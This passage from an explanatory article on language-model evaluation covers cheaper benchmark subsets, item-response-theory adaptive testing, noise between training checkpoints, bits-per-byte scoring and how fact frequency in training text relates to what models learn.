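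The study also did not test whether KR-Test scores predict scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. Zibakhsh and colleagues say this link must be established before developers can use the test as a substitute that takes less computation. The link may be weak, since a model can learn everything in a set of articles about birds and towns without getting better at law or anatomy. The KR-Test is better suited to the narrower job of showing whether fine-tuning on a known text changes which statements about that text the model is more likely to make.

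### Asking fewer questions

A developer can instead estimate a model's MMLU score with less compute by asking only some of the questions. If the model's accuracy on the full set is 70%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points, and will differ from 70% by about 3.7 points on average.

Choosing the questions carefully reduces this error. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, selected 100 questions to represent all of MMLU. They used earlier models' results to group questions with similar patterns of right and wrong answers, then took one question from each group and weighted it by the group's size. Bean and colleagues put the average error of this approach at about 2 points. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, report that evaluators can often cut HELM's computation by a factor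 of 100 or more with little loss of reliability.

The grouping requires results from many models on the full benchmark. Polo and colleagues used results from 319 models. Such results are publicly available for MMLU but not for a new benchmark. Bean and colleagues avoid this requirement by having GPT-4o rate each question on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science it requires, and then choosing a varied sample. Using 0.25% of the questions from a collection of six benchmarks, they estimated full scores with an average error of 3.2%.

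An error of 2 or 3 points is acceptable for placing a model roughly, but not for comparing similar ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated how far apart two models' accuracies must be for a small subset of MMLU-Pro to rank them reliably:

| Method | 50 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Anchor Points, which groups similar questions | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |
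| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |

With 100 questions, careful selection was only slightly better than random choice. Neighboring checkpoints usually differ by much less than 4 points, so none of these subsets would reliably show which checkpoint was better.

### Matching questions to the model

A question that a model is almost certain to get right reveals little about it, and neither does one that it is almost certain to get wrong. Item response theory, which exam designers developed for testing people, makes this idea precise. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

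p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Researchers estimate a and b from the results of many earlier models. The information that a question provides about θ is

I = a² · p · (1 − p).

Suppose the current estimate of a model's ability is 0 and four questions are available:

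| Question | a | b | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | −2 | 95% | 0.10 |
| Well matched | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Hard | 1.5 | 2 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Poorly discriminating | 0.4 | 0 | 50% | 0.04 |

An adaptive test starts with the well-matched question. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, a right answer raises the ability estimate from 0 to about 0.49, and a wrong one lowers it to about −0.49. The program then selects the most informative question at the new estimate, and repeats the process until it has asked enough questions. The standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so fifty questions as informative as the well-matched one would reduce it to 0.19. Reaching the same precision with questions like the less informative one would take more than 270.

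Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this method to the checkpoints of six models during pretraining. They used the results of 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks, including MMLU. To measure how much a score fluctuates, they added up the sizes of all its rises and falls between checkpoints and divided the total by the overall change. This ratio averaged 19.1 with 50 random questions per benchmark, 10.2 with 500 random questions, and 6.5 with 50 adaptive questions.

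The adaptive scores were also better at predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark. They reduced the average error from 15.2 places to 8.8 with 50 questions, but only from 9.1 to 8.3 with 500, so the method helps most when there are few questions.

Gains can be smaller in everyday use. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compares several methods of choosing questions for testing a data-analysis agent, whose full benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. With 200 questions, the best adaptive method had an average error of 1.03 points, compared with 1.79 for random choice. The team still adopted a fixed subset with a spread of difficulties because it was simpler to operate.

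Adaptive tests also depend on the models used to set them up. The method can't measure how hard a question is if none of those models could answer it, so it gives all such questions about the same difficulty. A new model stronger than all earlier ones will soon reach these questions, where the test can no longer measure its ability precisely. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly.

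### The same benchmark, with the same faults

A subset is good if it reproduces the full score, including the parts that don't come from stored facts. If clues in the options raise a model's MMLU score by five points, an accurate subset will include the same five-point gain. A model that loses marks because it can't match options to letters will lose them on the subset too.

Item response theory doesn't remove these effects either, since θ is whatever makes a model more likely to answer the questions correctly. It could make some of them worse, because if models differ mainly in how well they handle lettered options, the questions that best separate them may be those that depend most on this skill.

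Faulty questions have low discrimination because strong models often get them "wrong" and weak ones "right". In sets of 100 MMLU questions, Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method included an average of 0.01 that reviewers had marked as mislabeled, compared with 0.75 for random choice.

Both the KR-Test and a subset of MMLU save money, but the subset estimates the full MMLU score with more error, while the KR-Test measures something else. The 80,000 tokens that 1,000 KR-Test items might use would cover about 114 MMLU questions.

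### Noise between checkpoints

A score can change from one checkpoint to the next even if the model has learned almost nothing in between. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Running the full benchmark doesn't remove this noise, because it comes from the model, not the choice of questions.

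One way to compare benchmarks is to divide the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar models by the typical variation in score between late checkpoints of one model, after scaling both by the average score. A ratio of 10 means the gap between models is about ten times the noise between checkpoints.

They then replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. If the answer is "Sarajevo", which has eight bytes, and training raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.04, bits per byte falls from 0.83 to 0.58. But accuracy stays at zero if the model still assigns another city a higher probability.

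| Benchmark | Ratio with usual score | Ratio with bits per byte | Rankings predicted with usual score | Rankings predicted with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 | 68.3% | 85.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |

The last two columns show how often two 150-million-parameter models, trained on different texts, ranked in the same order as two 1-billion-parameter models trained on those texts. The improvement for TriviaQA is especially useful, since very small models write few correct answers to its questions. However, the study ranked the models by the same measure at both sizes, so the figures show that bits per byte is consistent across sizes, not that it predicts which large model will answer more questions correctly. Bits per byte also ignores wrong answers, so a model can improve on it by learning that a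 city name should come next, which raises the probability of "Belgrade" as well as "Sarajevo".

Leaving out noisy subjects can also help. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects improved the ratio and raised the share of correctly predicted rankings by 2.6 points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that noisy subjects may have faulty questions, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most label errors were also among the 20 noisiest by this ratio. But about seven would be expected by chance, so the evidence is weak. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions for MMLU only from 91.5% to 91.6%.

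### Scores that level off

Multiple-choice scores can be uninformative both early and late in training. Early on, a model may be unable to use lettered options, even for facts it can already supply in another format. Later, the scores may stop rising. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) points out that in the public logs for OLMo-2, scores on 16 multiple-choice tasks leveled off about halfway through pretraining, while perplexity kept improving.

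This doesn't settle whether the model had stopped learning facts. Perplexity could have improved for other reasons, and the benchmarks could have been too insensitive to show continued learning. Hofmann and colleagues found an example of the second problem in OLMo2-7B. During the last 30% of pretraining, the model's accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, showed no clear upward trend, but its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen questions from the same benchmark kept rising to the end.

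Sharma and colleagues instead propose a completion test made automatically from academic papers. A program cuts a sentence off before a technical term and records where the model ranks that term among all possible next tokens. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning stops after "Experience", and the missing word is "Replay". A move from 40th place to 12th counts as progress, though an accuracy test would score the model as wrong both times.

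On papers about physics and society, OLMo-2's ranks improved sharply in the first 5% or so of pretraining. They then leveled off, much more gradually than the multiple-choice scores did, and improved again when the developers switched to higher-quality text. For papers on AI, the test's results correlated at 0.99 with those from 281 prompts taken from a textbook, but that comparison covered only six models, and both tests used the same completion format. The ranks could partly reflect how familiar a model is with academic writing, so they are better evidence of learning a field's language than of learning particular facts.

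### Following single facts

A total score can also hide differences in how results change across kinds of questions. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed 16,239 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, through the pretraining of six models. They sorted the questions using eight other models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year. Some questions and their answers were about equally predictable to all eight models, while the predictability of others varied with the year of the training data.

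At the earliest checkpoints, the models did about equally well on both groups. By the end, they did better on the variable group in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 7.3 points after correcting for chance. Differences in difficulty explain part of this gap. Adjusting for how predictable each question was on average reduced it to 3.7 points, and further adjustments reduced it to 1.4. The causes are uncertain, but accuracy on questions that look equally hard early in training can diverge later, and a single average would not show this.

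How often a fact appears in the training text is easier to interpret. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and, for each fact, counted the sentences that mentioned both its subject and its answer. They tested the models by likelihood scoring, using statements such as "The capital of Uganda is…" with several possible endings.

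Among models with the Llama design, going from 208 million to 360 million parameters raised accuracy on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences from 29.1% to 32.7%. On more frequent facts, the smaller model scored 88.7% and the larger 85.4%. The overall scores imply that only about 3% of the facts were that frequent, so the small drop means little. A test of only these frequent facts would have shown no benefit from the larger size.

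Christoph and colleagues had considered recording the moment when a model learns each fact, but a model may answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one. They instead modeled the chance of a right answer as a function of x, the number of sentences:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀/(1 + x)^α).

A higher α means the model learns more from each repetition. With their estimates for the larger Llama model (L₀ = 0, x₀ = 0.88 and α = 0.12), the chance is 12% for a fact that never appears, 34% after 10 sentences and 62% after 1,000. The 12% presumably reflects guesses and uncounted mentions. The model's actual accuracy is 85.4%, so the curve seems too low for frequent facts. This makes α more useful for comparing models than for predicting when a model will learn a given fact.

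Gottesman and colleagues also found that models forget facts as well as learn them, and that both happen more with frequent facts. If a model learns 3% of the tested facts between two checkpoints and forgets 2%, its score rises by only one percentage point even though 5% of its answers have changed.

Some of this apparent forgetting may be noise. If the right answer's probability falls from 0.31 to 0.29 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30, the model's answer changes but what it has stored has hardly changed. Recording both probabilities at each checkpoint would help distinguish such noise from a real loss, in which the right answer's probability falls a long way and stays low.
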